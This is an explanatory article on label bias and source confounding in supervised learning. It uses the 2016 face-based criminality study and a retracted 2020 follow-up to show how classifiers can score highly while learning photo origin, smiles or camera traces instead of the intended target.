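# Label bias in supervised learning: how training labels can encode the wrong target

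## What does a classifier learn when it learns from labels?

In supervised learning, a program works out a rule from examples that come with answers, called labels. If the labels are categories (spam or not spam, tumour or no tumour), the rule is called a classifier. Label bias is a systematic gap between the labels and what the designers wanted the classifier to predict. It matters because a classifier can reproduce its labels almost perfectly and still be wrong about the world, and the usual test does not reveal the error. In a well-known example, a 2016 study claimed to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, but critics thought its classifier was detecting smiles and photo sources.

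A simpler case, from Diochnos's *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), is a program meant to tell cats from dogs in photographs. The program receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, so a greyscale picture 128 pixels wide and 128 high becomes 16,384 numbers. These numbers are the features, x. Somebody has also marked each photograph 1 for cat or 0 for dog, and that mark is the label, L. The designers want to know which animal was actually in front of the camera. That animal is the target, Y, whether or not the label is correct.

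When classifying pictures of cats and dogs, people rarely distinguish L from Y, because a second look at the picture settles most disputes. Other targets are harder to check. A lender wants to predict creditworthiness but has records of who defaulted, and an employer wants to predict job performance but has supervisors' reviews. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives both pairs as examples of a proxy label, which records something related to the target instead of the target itself.

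During training, the classifier takes in a photograph and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the label is 1. A formula called the loss turns the distance between p and the actual label into a penalty. The training procedure goes through the whole collection many times, making small adjustments to the classifier's internal settings to reduce the average penalty.

A program with enough settings could bring the penalty close to zero by memorising every photograph, but that would not help it classify a new one. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual for the popular software library scikit-learn, therefore calls testing a model on its own training data "a methodological mistake". Developers instead set some examples aside for testing. With 1,000 photographs, they might train on 800 and test on the other 200. If the classifier's answer matches the label on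 190 of those 200, its held-out accuracy is 95 per cent. Cross-validation extends this idea by using every photograph for both training and testing. Developers might split the photographs into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has served once as the test, and average the five scores. In both methods, the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, and the score counts matches with that collection's labels.

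### The target is missing from the calculation

Suppose the collection contains 100 photographs of a dark furry shape asleep on a sofa, so alike that the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 70 of them are labeled "cat". The classifier has to give all 100 the same p. If the loss is the squared error, (L − p)², then p = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 on each of the 70 and 0.81 on each of the other 30, an average of 0.25. Setting p = 0.5 also gives an average of 0.25. The average loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.21.

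The general case takes one line. Write q for P(L=1|x), the chance that an example with features x has the label 1. The expected squared error at that x is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, so the error is smallest when p equals q. The other common loss, log loss or cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Its expected value is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and setting the derivative to zero still gives p = q, as Berzal (2025) shows in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*.

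Richard and Lippmann (1991) proved both results for networks with any number of classes in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*. In the more general form of their result, the network estimates the probability, given the input, that the "desired output" supplied by the trainer equals 1. This is also the probability of the true class if the trainer supplied the true class, but the two may differ otherwise.

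So the calculation doesn't use Y. If 30 of the 70 photographs labelled "cat" in the sofa example show small dogs, and the other labels are right, the penalties don't change. The best answer is still 0.7, although the chance that such a photograph shows a cat is only 0.4.

The proofs describe the best attainable answer, which a real network may miss. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) assumes that the model is flexible enough to express that answer and that training finds it. Richard and Lippmann saw the estimates get worse in simulations with too little data or too small a network, and they also require each class to be as common in the training data as it is in use. But more photographs and a larger network bring p closer to P(L=1|x), so if L is a poor stand-in for Y, the classifier copies L more exactly.

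### Noise, bias and confounding

Label noise is random when every example of a class is equally likely to be mislabeled, regardless of its features. An annotator who hits the wrong key on one photograph in ten, whatever the photograph shows, produces this kind of noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes a symmetric form, in which all classes have the same error rate, from a class-conditional form, in which cats may be mislabeled more often than dogs but every cat is equally likely to be mislabeled.

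Symmetric errors largely wash out. If a tenth of the labels are wrong in this way, a classifier that is truly mistaken about 5 per cent of the animals will disagree with the labels on 14 per cent, and one that is truly mistaken about 20 per cent will disagree on 26. Both scores look worse than they should, but the better classifier still comes out ahead. Diochnos gives this preserved ordering as the reason why training on such labels can succeed, though the number of examples it takes depends on the noise rate. (Where the two classes have different error rates, the cut-off between "cat" and "dog" may have to move away from one half.)

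Suppose another annotator types accurately but mistakes every Pomeranian for a cat, and Pomeranians make up a tenth of the photographs. Again, 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, but the errors now follow something visible in the picture, so a classifier can learn them. A classifier that named every animal correctly would match 90 per cent of these labels, while one that called every Pomeranian a cat could match all of them, so training pushes towards the second. This is label bias, a systematic gap between label and target that varies with the features or with the group a person belongs to. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that trace the outlines of objects in images, cites earlier work in which models were robust to random noise but performed worse with even modest levels of bias.

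When the examples are people, the gap between the label and the intended target can differ between social groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed low oxygen roughly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, according to research cited in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022). A classifier trained to predict the oximeter's readings would reproduce this difference. Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of faulty measurement from what they call a construct gap, where the label records something different from the target, as when a college uses grade averages to measure a student's success.

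Their formal definition compares groups. Label bias is present if

P(L = Y | G = g) ≠ P(L = Y | G ≠ g),

that is, if label and target agree more often, or less often, inside some group g than outside it. The formula counts errors without regard to their direction, which is a weakness. If a tenth of the women in a dataset have a wrong 1 and a tenth of the men have a wrong 0, the two rates of agreement are equal, and yet every error favours the women. The wider definition, a systematic gap that varies with features or group, takes in that case as well.

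Source confounding is a different problem because it can arise even when every label is right. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a researcher who wants to tell criminals from non-criminals by their photographs, but whose collection shows all the criminals in black hats and all the non-criminals in white ones. The classifier may learn the colour of the hat, score 100 per cent and be useless at detecting criminals. Even if the researcher knows exactly who has committed a crime, so that L equals Y for every person in the collection, P(L=1|x) is still 1 for any face under a black hat and 0 for any face under a white one. The classifier has estimated these probabilities correctly for the collection, but they are wrong wherever hats have nothing to do with crime.

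In real datasets, the features that give away the label are usually less obvious than a hat. They arise when researchers collect the examples of each class in different ways, which leaves traces that reveal the label. Bowyer and colleagues warn that deep neural networks will pick up any consistent difference between the two sets of images. In the 2016 study, the criminals' photographs came from the police and the others came from the web.

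A dataset can have both source confounding, where the label correlates with irrelevant features of the images, and label bias, where the label doesn't match the target. Fixing one doesn't fix the other. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to identify criminals from photographs, and hats are more common in one class than the other. Photographing everyone again without hats, in the same room and with the same camera, would remove that difference. But if everyone the police had arrested was labeled "criminal", some of those people are innocent, and the classifier will still learn to predict arrest as well as it can. Relabeling the original photographs with perfect knowledge of guilt would correct the labels but wouldn't remove the hats.

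### Why the held-out score stays high

Held-out accuracy is good at catching memorisation, but it doesn't show that a classifier has learned the intended target. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions under which a score on held-out examples is a fair estimate of performance on new ones: the test examples played no part in building the classifier, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. The hat collection can meet all of these conditions. If 200 of its photographs are held out, every criminal among them still wears a black hat. Five-fold cross-validation has the same problem, because it only divides the same photographs into five groups. The Pomeranian collection can also meet the conditions, because the same annotator labelled the training and test photographs.

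The classifier is guaranteed to keep matching the labels only on new examples from the same source, labelled by the same process. Diochnos calls a score measured against such labels a "disagreement rate" and reserves "risk" for error against labels known to be honest. Freiesleben and Zezulka also hold that a score measures performance relative to one dataset and one learning problem. The best programs now read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test collection, with about 99.87 per cent accuracy, but claiming that they can read handwriting in general requires further assumptions about how well the collection represents that task.

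Random noise in the labels lowers a classifier's score. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, even a perfect classifier scores only about 90 per cent, and a developer may wonder why, though hard pictures would have the same effect. Label bias and source confounding may not lower the score at all, and a giveaway such as the hats raises it.

Li and colleagues showed that a biased label can reverse the conclusion drawn from a held-out test. They used a dataset from the 1994 US census whose label is 1 if an adult earned more than $50,000 a year and 0 otherwise. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women were labelled 1. The researchers then invented a target by switching randomly chosen women from 0 to 1 until the rates for both sexes matched. They trained classifiers on the original labels, let an algorithm designed to promote fairness choose which examples to add, and tested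 the results on the 30 per cent of the data they had held out. Measured against the original labels, the classifier was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed somewhat as examples were added. Measured against the invented target, it was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. A team with only the original labels would have concluded that more data was reducing the disparity. Because the target was invented, the experiment is not evidence that the census recorded anyone's income wrongly.

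Whether those income labels are biased depends on what they are used for. They may accurately record who earned more than $50,000, but as a measure of what people contribute to the economy, they leave out unpaid domestic work, much of it done by women. Because the same data can suit one target and not another, Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone; someone has to state the target first. Even the Pomeranian labels are wrong only because the designers said they wanted the species. If they had wanted to group the animals by size, the annotator's labels would have been more useful than the correct species labels.

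Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", which they credit to Chouldechova and colleagues, to expose such differences. Designers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns remain. For a model that classifies cats and dogs, there may be none. If a model predicted every arrest, designers would still want to know whom the police arrest and whom they overlook.

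## What did the 2016 criminality study do, and was it detecting smiles?

On 13 November 2016, Wu and Zhang, two computer scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, posted a paper called *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*. They reported that their best classifier could tell criminals from non-criminals in photographs almost 90 per cent of the time, and took this as evidence that a face reveals criminality. The Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso had made a similar claim in the nineteenth century. After studying the anatomy of hundreds of criminals, he concluded that they were born criminals and could be recognised by their jaws, foreheads and ears. Other scientists had discredited his theory by the middle of the twentieth century.

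The new paper soon drew criticism. In The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals*, Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at Microsoft Research, called it "literal phrenology", a reference to the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. In May 2017 Wu and Zhang released a revised version and a set of replies, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. The comparison with phrenology doesn't explain the classifier's 90 per cent accuracy, though. If faces don't reveal criminality, the classifier must have found some other difference between the two sets of photographs.

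### The photographs and the classifiers

The study's 1,856 photographs show Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair, scars or other markings. Wu and Zhang labelled 730 of them criminal. China's Ministry of Public Security and several provincial police departments had published 330 of these as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. Wu and Zhang stress that all 730 were ordinary identity photographs, not mugshots. A program collected the 1,126 photographs labelled non-criminal from the web. They show waiters, construction workers, drivers, estate agents, doctors, lawyers and professors, and about half of the men have university degrees.

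Wu and Zhang's breakdown of offenders by type of crime adds up to 771, which is 41 more than the study's total of 730. They count 235 men who had committed violent crimes, such as murder and robbery, and a "remaining 536" with convictions for non-violent ones, such as theft and fraud. The error doesn't affect the accuracy figures, because the classifiers never used the type of crime.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that the collection is a case of source confounding, because the source of each picture always matches its label. To make the two sets look alike, Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, removed the background, lined the faces up, resized them to 80 by 80 pixels and discarded the colour. They then adjusted every picture to have the same mix of light and dark pixels as the average of the whole collection. These steps remove much of the effect of lighting,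 but they leave the men's facial expressions.

Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier. K-nearest neighbours finds the training photographs most similar to a new one and assigns the majority label among them. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. A convolutional neural network learns visual patterns that separate the classes directly from the pixels. For this last one, they retrained all the layers of an existing design, AlexNet, on their face photographs.

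The three simpler classifiers worked from summaries of each face instead of raw pixels. The four summaries were the positions of landmarks (such as the corners of the eyes and mouth and the tip of the nose), a compressed description of the face's regions, a count of small texture patterns, and all three combined. Pairing each classifier with each summary gave twelve set-ups, and the neural network made thirteen. Wu and Zhang tested each set-up by ten-fold cross-validation and repeated this ten times with different random splits.

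The neural network did best, with an average held-out accuracy of 89.51 per cent. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would score 60.7 per cent, because 1,126 of the 1,856 photographs have that label. The support vector machine scored 88.98 per cent when it had all the summaries. Even with only the landmark positions, the three simpler classifiers scored between 79 and 84 per cent.

A classifier's accuracy depends on the cut-off score it uses to separate criminals from non-criminals, so Wu and Zhang also reported the AUC, or "area under the curve", which doesn't depend on any one cut-off. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the criminals the classifier correctly identifies and what share of the non-criminals it wrongly flags. The area under it is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen criminal's photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen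 non-criminal's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.954, so it would rank about 95 pairs in 100 correctly. The other three classifiers ranged from 0.867 for logistic regression to 0.930 for the support vector machine.

With four methods in agreement, there is little doubt that the two sets of photographs differ. Whether the men differ is another matter.

### Lips, mouth corners and eyes

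To see what separated the sets, Wu and Zhang ran a program that picks out the most useful regions of an image. It marked areas around the corners of the eyes, the mouth and the groove above the upper lip. They took three measurements in those areas: the curvature of the upper lip, the angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth, and the distance between the inner corners of the eyes. They rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1.

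| Measurement | Criminal average | Non-criminal average | Criminals compared with non-criminals | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-lip curvature | 0.5809 | 0.4855 | 19.6% larger | 0.66 |
| Nose-mouth angle | 0.2955 | 0.3860 | 23.4% smaller | 0.74 |
| Inner-eye distance | 0.3887 | 0.4118 | 5.6% shorter | 0.18 |

Wu and Zhang write that the criminals' lips were 23.4 per cent more curved and the angle 19.6 per cent smaller, but their own averages show that they swapped the two figures. On the rescaled measurements they used, the lips were 19.6 per cent more curved and the angle was 23.4 per cent smaller. Because of the rescaling, the angle was not 23.4 per cent smaller in degrees.

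The last column divides each gap by the standard deviation, the typical spread among men with the same label, calculated from the variances that Wu and Zhang report. Even for the angle, the gap is less than one standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about one non-criminal in five has a smaller angle than the average criminal. By this measure, the groups differ much less in the eyes than in the mouth. Wu and Zhang used a different measure, the Hellinger distance, which compares whole distributions and runs from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones with no overlap. On that scale the three features are closer together, at 0.32 for the lip, 0.39 for the angle and 0.30 for the eyes.

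### The case for smiles

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who taught a University of Washington course on spotting bad quantitative arguments, thought smiles explained the mouth measurements. Their case study *Criminal machine learning*, on the Calling Bullshit course website, argues that the non-criminals were more likely to be smiling because of where the photographs came from. Someone had put the non-criminals' pictures on websites, presumably to make a good impression, and the men themselves may have chosen which pictures to use. The criminals' pictures were identity photographs, which are not chosen to flatter.

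A smile pulls the corners of the mouth apart and straightens the upper lip. Men who aren't smiling therefore have, on average, a smaller nose-mouth angle and a more curved upper lip than men who are. Wu and Zhang found that criminals differed from non-criminals in the same two ways. Bergstrom and West concluded that Wu and Zhang had confused facial features, which hardly change, with facial expressions, which depend on the situation.

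Later measurements support the part about the angle. Banditsaowapak and Cheng (2025), in *Effects of varying anteroposterior craniodentofacial morphologies on three-dimensional smile variables*, scanned the faces of 119 Taiwanese adults at rest and while they said "cheese". The average width of the mouth grew from about 47.5 to 58 millimetres, and the left corner, for which they give figures, rose by almost 6. Both movements widen the angle. If the corners of a man's mouth lie 35 millimetres below the tip of his nose when his face is at rest, these averages would take the angle from about 68 degrees to about 90 as seen from the front. (A faint smile would change it less.)

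The same scans provide less clear evidence about the lip. Banditsaowapak and Cheng measured the angle at the middle of the upper lip between lines to the two corners of the mouth, and it hardly changed. Group averages ranged from 94 to 104 degrees at rest and from 97 to 103 in a smile. But they measured the angle in three dimensions, and a smile also moves the corners of the mouth back by about 11 millimetres. A photograph from the front doesn't show that movement, so the angle in a photograph may change differently. To show that smiling straightens the lip, Bergstrom and West just invite readers to try it in a mirror.

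Wu and Zhang's paper includes six sample photographs, three of criminals and three of non-criminals. Bergstrom and West thought all three criminals were frowning or scowling and all three non-criminals were faintly smiling. They saw the same contrast in the composite faces Wu and Zhang made by averaging each set. Wu and Zhang could hardly tell these averages apart, so they sorted the faces into clusters and made a composite for each, four for the criminals and three for the non-criminals. Bergstrom and West found the difference in expression even plainer in those composites.

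The composites are better evidence than the six samples because they draw on the whole collection. If half the men in each group smiled, six photographs drawn at random would split this way only once in 64 times. But Wu and Zhang didn't say how they chose the six, and Bergstrom and West judged the expressions themselves, knowing each picture's label. Bergstrom and West had emailed Wu and Zhang with questions and at first got no answer. They never ran the classifier or saw the other 1,850 photographs, so they couldn't count the smiles. They acknowledged that the six might not be representative, but they went further than their evidence when they wrote that detecting the source of the photographs was "all" the algorithm was doing.

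Wu and Zhang asked 50 Chinese students whether each of the seven cluster composites looked like a criminal, and on average the students sorted them as the labels did. This result fits either explanation, because the students would be expected to sort them the same way if the non-criminal composites were smiling. Earlier research cited by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021) in *The Effect of the Intensity of Happy Expression on Social Perception* found that people rate smiling faces as more trustworthy and less aggressive.

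Two of the study's findings don't follow from smiling. One is the distance between the eyes, since a smile doesn't move their inner corners closer together or further apart in any obvious way. The distance between the camera and the face might explain this finding. For *Focal Length Affects Depicted Shape and Perception of Facial Images* (2016), Třebický, Fialová and colleagues photographed 45 people with three focal lengths, moving the camera each time so that the head filled the same part of the frame. The shortest focal length, with the camera closest, made the same faces look rounder, with larger and wider-set eyes. If photographers tended to stand closer for the web portraits than for the identity photographs, the non-criminals' eyes would appear further apart, as they did in Wu and Zhang's data. This is a guess, because nobody has published the camera settings, but Třebický and colleagues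 warn that photographs downloaded from the internet may differ systematically in this way.

Wu and Zhang also reported that criminals' faces vary more than other people's, which they called their most important discovery. They measured the distance between two faces by the shortest chain of similar faces linking them. The average distance was largest between two criminals, smaller between a criminal and a non-criminal, and smallest between two non-criminals. From this they inferred a "law of normality" for the faces of law-abiding people. Bergstrom and West don't discuss this finding, and a difference in smiling wouldn't obviously produce it. But Wu and Zhang were comparing the same two collections of photographs, so the extra variety could come from how the police photographs were taken or gathered.

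### How much could a smile explain?

Suppose 90 per cent of the men in the criminal photographs aren't smiling and 80 per cent of the men in the non-criminal photographs are. (These figures are invented.) A program that used only the rule "no smile means criminal" would correctly classify 657 of the 730 criminal photographs and 901 of the 1,126 non-criminal ones. That is 1,558 out of 1,856, or 84 per cent, which is about the accuracy logistic regression achieved from the landmark positions, which include the corners of the mouth.

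The rule's accuracy depends heavily on how many of the web portraits show a smile. If only 40 per cent do, the rule scores just under 60 per cent, slightly worse than always answering "non-criminal". For the rule to reach the neural network's 89.51 per cent, at least 83 per cent of the non-criminals would have to be smiling, even if none of the criminals were.

There is some reason to doubt that so many were smiling. *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs' smiles with corporate performance* gives an average smile intensity of 3.09 for 251 Western business leaders and 1.14 for 158 leaders from other countries, including China, Japan and South Korea. An American reader may therefore picture broader smiles on a company's staff page than a Chinese company's page would contain. Faint smiles would also count if a classifier can detect them, but the comparison makes it less likely that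 smiling accounts for the whole score.

Smiling doesn't have to explain the whole score. The classifiers could combine expression with any other trace of where the photographs came from, and later experiments showed that differences in origin can produce scores this high without any information about criminality. The mouth measurements suggest that smiling is probably one of several differences between the police photographs and the web photographs, but nobody has shown how much of the score it accounts for. To find out, someone would have to test the trained classifiers on pictures of the same men with and without a smile, which neither Bergstrom and West nor Wu and Zhang did.

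### The authors' replies

Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for facial expressions such as smiling and looking sad, but not for what they called faint micro-expressions, such as "relaxed vs. strained". They also claimed this control in the abstract of the 2016 paper, but the criteria they listed for choosing photographs were nationality, sex, age, facial hair and scars, not expression. In the 2017 version they added that they had measured lip curvature on photographs of men with neutral faces. They didn't report who judged the faces neutral, or how.

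Wu and Zhang also denied that the composites showed smiles. Their Chinese students and colleagues couldn't see any, even when prompted to look, though the non-criminal faces seemed somewhat more relaxed to them. Wu and Zhang suggested that the disagreement might be cultural.

This is plausible up to a point. *Eyes Are Windows to the Chinese Soul*, a study of how people tell real smiles from fake ones, describes evidence that viewers in Eastern cultures may weigh the mouth and the eyes differently from Western viewers. But Chinese viewers can recognise a faint smile. Li, Jiang and colleagues showed 30 students 132 photographs of Chinese people smiling, half of them slightly and with their mouths closed, and asked them to choose the emotion from eight options. The students chose "happy" 93 to 94 per cent of the time, so even if they recognised every broad smile, they must have recognised at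 least about 87 per cent of the faint ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because the people in those photographs had posed their smiles from a model, whereas Wu and Zhang's colleagues were looking at blends of many faces. The students may also have got used to answering "happy", since every photograph showed a smile.

The dispute over what to call the expression matters less than it seems, because looking relaxed or strained depends on the occasion, as smiling does, and a classifier can use either. Wu and Zhang conceded most of what Bergstrom and West needed when they granted that the non-criminals looked more relaxed and that they hadn't controlled for it. They also said that organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the non-criminal photographs for their websites. They meant this as a defence, to show that the pictures weren't selfies, but it confirms that many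 were taken to present a business to its customers.

Other critics had noticed that some of the men in the sample portraits wore white shirt collars and others didn't. Wu and Zhang had a good answer to this, because they had cropped the portraits to the face before training and printed the full versions only as illustrations. Bergstrom and West had assumed this and did not use the collars in their criticism.

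The collars led Wu and Zhang to admit that they hadn't controlled for socioeconomic status. Confidentiality kept them from getting the information they needed, and they expected their classifiers to do worse with that control. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees, but there is no corresponding figure for the criminals. If the criminals were poorer and less educated on average, anything in a photograph that reflects money or education would help predict the label.

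Such signs may come more from the photograph than from the face. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which people guessed whether strangers were rich or poor. They were right about 57 per cent of the time with pictures from dating websites, but only 51.5 per cent with pictures taken under standard conditions. A trained network may detect more than people can, but these results suggest that making everyone pose in the same way removes much of the information about class.

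Wu and Zhang worked hardest to address the suspicion that the network was recognising cameras. Different cameras leave faint patterns in a picture, and so does file compression. The 2017 version describes smoothing away the compression traces and then adding random speckle to the photographs to mask any camera traces. The network's accuracy fell from 89.51 per cent to 82.65 per cent with a little speckle and to 76.88 per cent when the speckle was visible. The three simpler classifiers still scored between 77 and 79 per cent at the higher speckle level when they used only landmark positions.

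A camera's faint patterns don't move the corner of a man's mouth, so the landmark results are good evidence that the classifiers were using more than those patterns. But they aren't evidence against smiles, which do move it and remain visible through speckle. Another check isn't evidence against smiles either. Wu and Zhang took four casual photographs each of ten male students and found that the classifiers' answers were consistent more than 83 per cent of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and Wu and Zhang didn't report how many of the students were classified as criminals.

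Wu and Zhang also said that critics had mistaken their purpose, which was only to find out whether a machine could acquire humanlike first impressions of strangers, and that criminality had seemed an easy test case. But a classifier learns from the labels it receives, and theirs recorded whether each man's photo came from the police or the web, not what impression he made on people. They conceded that treating court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal had been a serious oversight. To teach a machine first impressions, they would have needed people's first impressions as labels. The only ones they collected were 50 students' opinions of seven composite faces, which they used after training. The revised paper did not adopt the more modest aim either. Its abstract states that the classifiers "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces, whereas the original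 described producing evidence for it.

### What random labels can rule out

Critics also suspected overfitting, because the study used only 1,856 photographs. An overfitted classifier memorises quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Wu and Zhang had tested for this in the original paper. They gave each photograph a new label at random, as if by tossing a coin, and repeated the training and testing. The average accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They got similar results when they randomly labelled only the criminal photographs or only the non-criminal ones. In three further collections of 1,500 photographs, showing Chinese women, white men and white women, no classifier correctly identified more than 53 per cent of the faces that had been randomly marked positive.

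Random labels contain nothing to learn, so a score well above 50 per cent would have meant a flaw in the procedure, such as test photographs being included in the training set. The result of 48 per cent suggests that the scoring was sound. It is weaker evidence against overfitting than Wu and Zhang believed, because even a classifier that had memorised every training photograph would get only about half of the held-out random labels right. But together with the 89.51 per cent accuracy on held-out photographs with real labels, it makes memorisation a poor explanation. Bergstrom and West agreed that overfitting wasn't the problem.

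Confounding is different, because tossing a coin breaks the connection between the label and everything in the picture, including the smile. In the invented example, 80 per cent of the men labelled non-criminal and 10 per cent of those labelled criminal were smiling. After the coin tosses, about 52 per cent of the men in each group would be smiling. A program that looked only for smiles would score 84 per cent with the real labels and about 50 per cent with the random ones. A program that looked for some other trace of the website or the police file would get the same scores if the trace was equally common.

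Wu and Zhang observed this pattern and concluded that the jump in performance "can only be explained by intrinsic separability" of the two sets. Although the two sets of photographs can be separated, the test gives no reason to think that the two groups of men can be.

### A positive result for an ordinary man

Journalists had taken the accuracy of almost 90 per cent to mean that a man flagged by the classifier had a nine in ten chance of being a criminal. Wu and Zhang rightly called this the base rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare criminals are in the first place. To correct it they used Bayes' rule, which combines the rarity of a condition with the error rates of a test. With C for a criminal, N for a non-criminal and + for a positive result,

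P(C|+) = P(+|C) P(C) / [P(+|C) P(C) + P(+|N) P(N)].

They put the chance that the classifier flags a criminal at 0.89, the chance that it flags a non-criminal at 0.07, and the share of criminals at 0.0036, which they described as China's crime rate. This gives

0.89 × 0.0036 / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.0439,

or 4.39 per cent. In a population of 100,000 men, 360 would be criminals, and the classifier would flag about 320 of them. It would also flag about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. So only 320 of the 7,295 men it flagged would be criminals.

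The arithmetic is correct, but two of the inputs are questionable. The figure of 0.89 looks like the network's overall accuracy, when the formula needs the share of criminals it catches. If the network wrongly flags 7 per cent of non-criminals and is right 89.51 per cent of the time overall, it must catch about 84 per cent of criminals. Using that figure changes the answer only slightly, to 4.2 per cent. The crime rate of 0.0036 matters more, because a crime rate usually counts the offences committed in a year per inhabitant, not the share of men who are criminals. If that share were 2 per cent, the original formula would give a 21 per cent chance that a man the network flags is a criminal.

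Wu and Zhang hoped that the low figure of 4.39 per cent would reassure their critics, and they opposed any practical use of their methods. But that figure is twelve times the 0.36 per cent they started from. If it were right, the classifier would be extracting a good deal of information about a man from his photograph.

The calculation assumes that the classifier would make the same errors with the general public as it did with the original collection, where the 0.89 and the 0.07 were measured. In that collection, every criminal's picture came from the police and every other picture came from the web. Suppose instead that the classifier follows the smile rule and is applied to the identity photographs of all the men in China, and that 90 per cent of them aren't smiling, whether or not they have committed a crime. It would flag 90 per cent of the criminals and 90 per cent of everyone else,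 so the chance that a flagged man was a criminal would be 0.36 per cent, the same as before he was flagged.

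## How can the origin of the pictures give the label away?

In 2020 the *Journal of Big Data* published a study with an even higher score than Wu and Zhang's. Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall trained a convolutional neural network on 5,000 photographs labelled criminal and 5,000 labelled non-criminal, and it gave the right label 97 per cent of the time. They called this "a clear indicator" that a computer can tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They withdrew the paper later that year. Hashemi and Hall's *Retraction Note* (2020) gives one reason, that they hadn't sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. That was a serious lapse, but it doesn't affect whether the 97 per cent means what they thought it did.

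Bowyer and colleagues went through Hashemi and Hall's description of their data and found that the photographs labelled criminal were mugshots released for research by a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those labelled non-criminal came from five other collections of faces. Hashemi and Hall had tried to make the two sets look alike by keeping only front views with neutral expressions, turning the colour pictures grey and resizing everything to 128 by 128 pixels. Four differences still separated the two classes completely.

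| | Labelled criminal | Labelled non-criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | NIST mugshots | Five other collections |
| In front of the camera | Printed photographs, all digitised with one model of camera | Live people, photographed with various cameras |
| File format | PNG, which keeps every pixel exactly | JPG, which discards some detail to save space |
| Grey-scale | Grey from the start | Converted from colour by Hashemi and Hall |

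Each of these can leave a trace in the pixels, such as the camera and compression patterns that Wu and Zhang tried to hide. Forensic analysts can identify a camera from the noise its sensor leaves. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that the network may simply have learned to detect prints digitised with a Kodak MegaPixel1, the camera used for the mugshots. Resizing could have added another trace. Every cropped mugshot was at least 238 pixels wide and had to be shrunk, while some of the other faces were only 87 pixels wide and would have become blurry when enlarged.

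The two groups also differed in their share of women, who made up 4 per cent of the criminals and 25 per cent of the non-criminals, but a program that went by sex alone would have scored only 61 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues also couldn't reconcile the numbers of mugshots. NIST's web page lists 3,248 pictures of 1,573 people, yet Hashemi and Hall reported 5,000 front views. If some people appeared more than once, the same faces may have been used in both training and testing, which would also raise the score.

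Hashemi and Hall knew that the two sets of pictures came from different sources, but wrote that this "might have slightly contributed" to the result. Bowyer and colleagues thought it "infinitely more likely" that the network had used nothing else. Neither team measured the effect of the different sources. Given the differences in the table, the network could have reached 97 per cent without learning anything about criminals' faces, though this doesn't prove that it did.

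### A test on a third set of faces

To show how easy it is to get such a score, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 front-facing pictures from a NIST mugshot dataset and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a research collection of faces from the web. They labelled the first set criminal and the second non-criminal.

Bowyer and colleagues described each picture by the directions of its edges, using an older method than a neural network. The method divides the 128-by-128-pixel picture into 256 cells of 8 by 8 pixels and measures how much the brightness in each cell changes in each of ten directions. It then groups the cells into 225 overlapping squares of four, each with 4 × 10 numbers, which gives 9,000 numbers per picture. They trained a support vector machine on the numbers from 60 per cent of the pictures, and it gave the right label for 95.86 per cent of the rest.

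That is almost Hashemi and Hall's score, from a much simpler program. But the score alone doesn't show what the program was using. The people in the mugshots had at least been arrested, so anyone who believes in criminal faces could reply that the program had recognized such faces by their edges. Edges also follow beards, hairlines and smiles, so the program may have picked up differences between the people as well as between the cameras.

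Bowyer and colleagues therefore gave the trained program 689 faces from FERET, another research collection, after converting them to greyscale and resizing them in the same way. They expected that few or none of these people had been convicted of a crime. A program that could recognise criminals with an error rate of about 4 per cent would have flagged about 29 of them. This program flagged about 434, or 63 per cent.

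The program had learned to tell which of two collections a picture resembles, and it had to choose one even when the picture came from neither. The 63 per cent depends on how FERET's pictures happen to look, and another collection might have produced 10 or 90 per cent.

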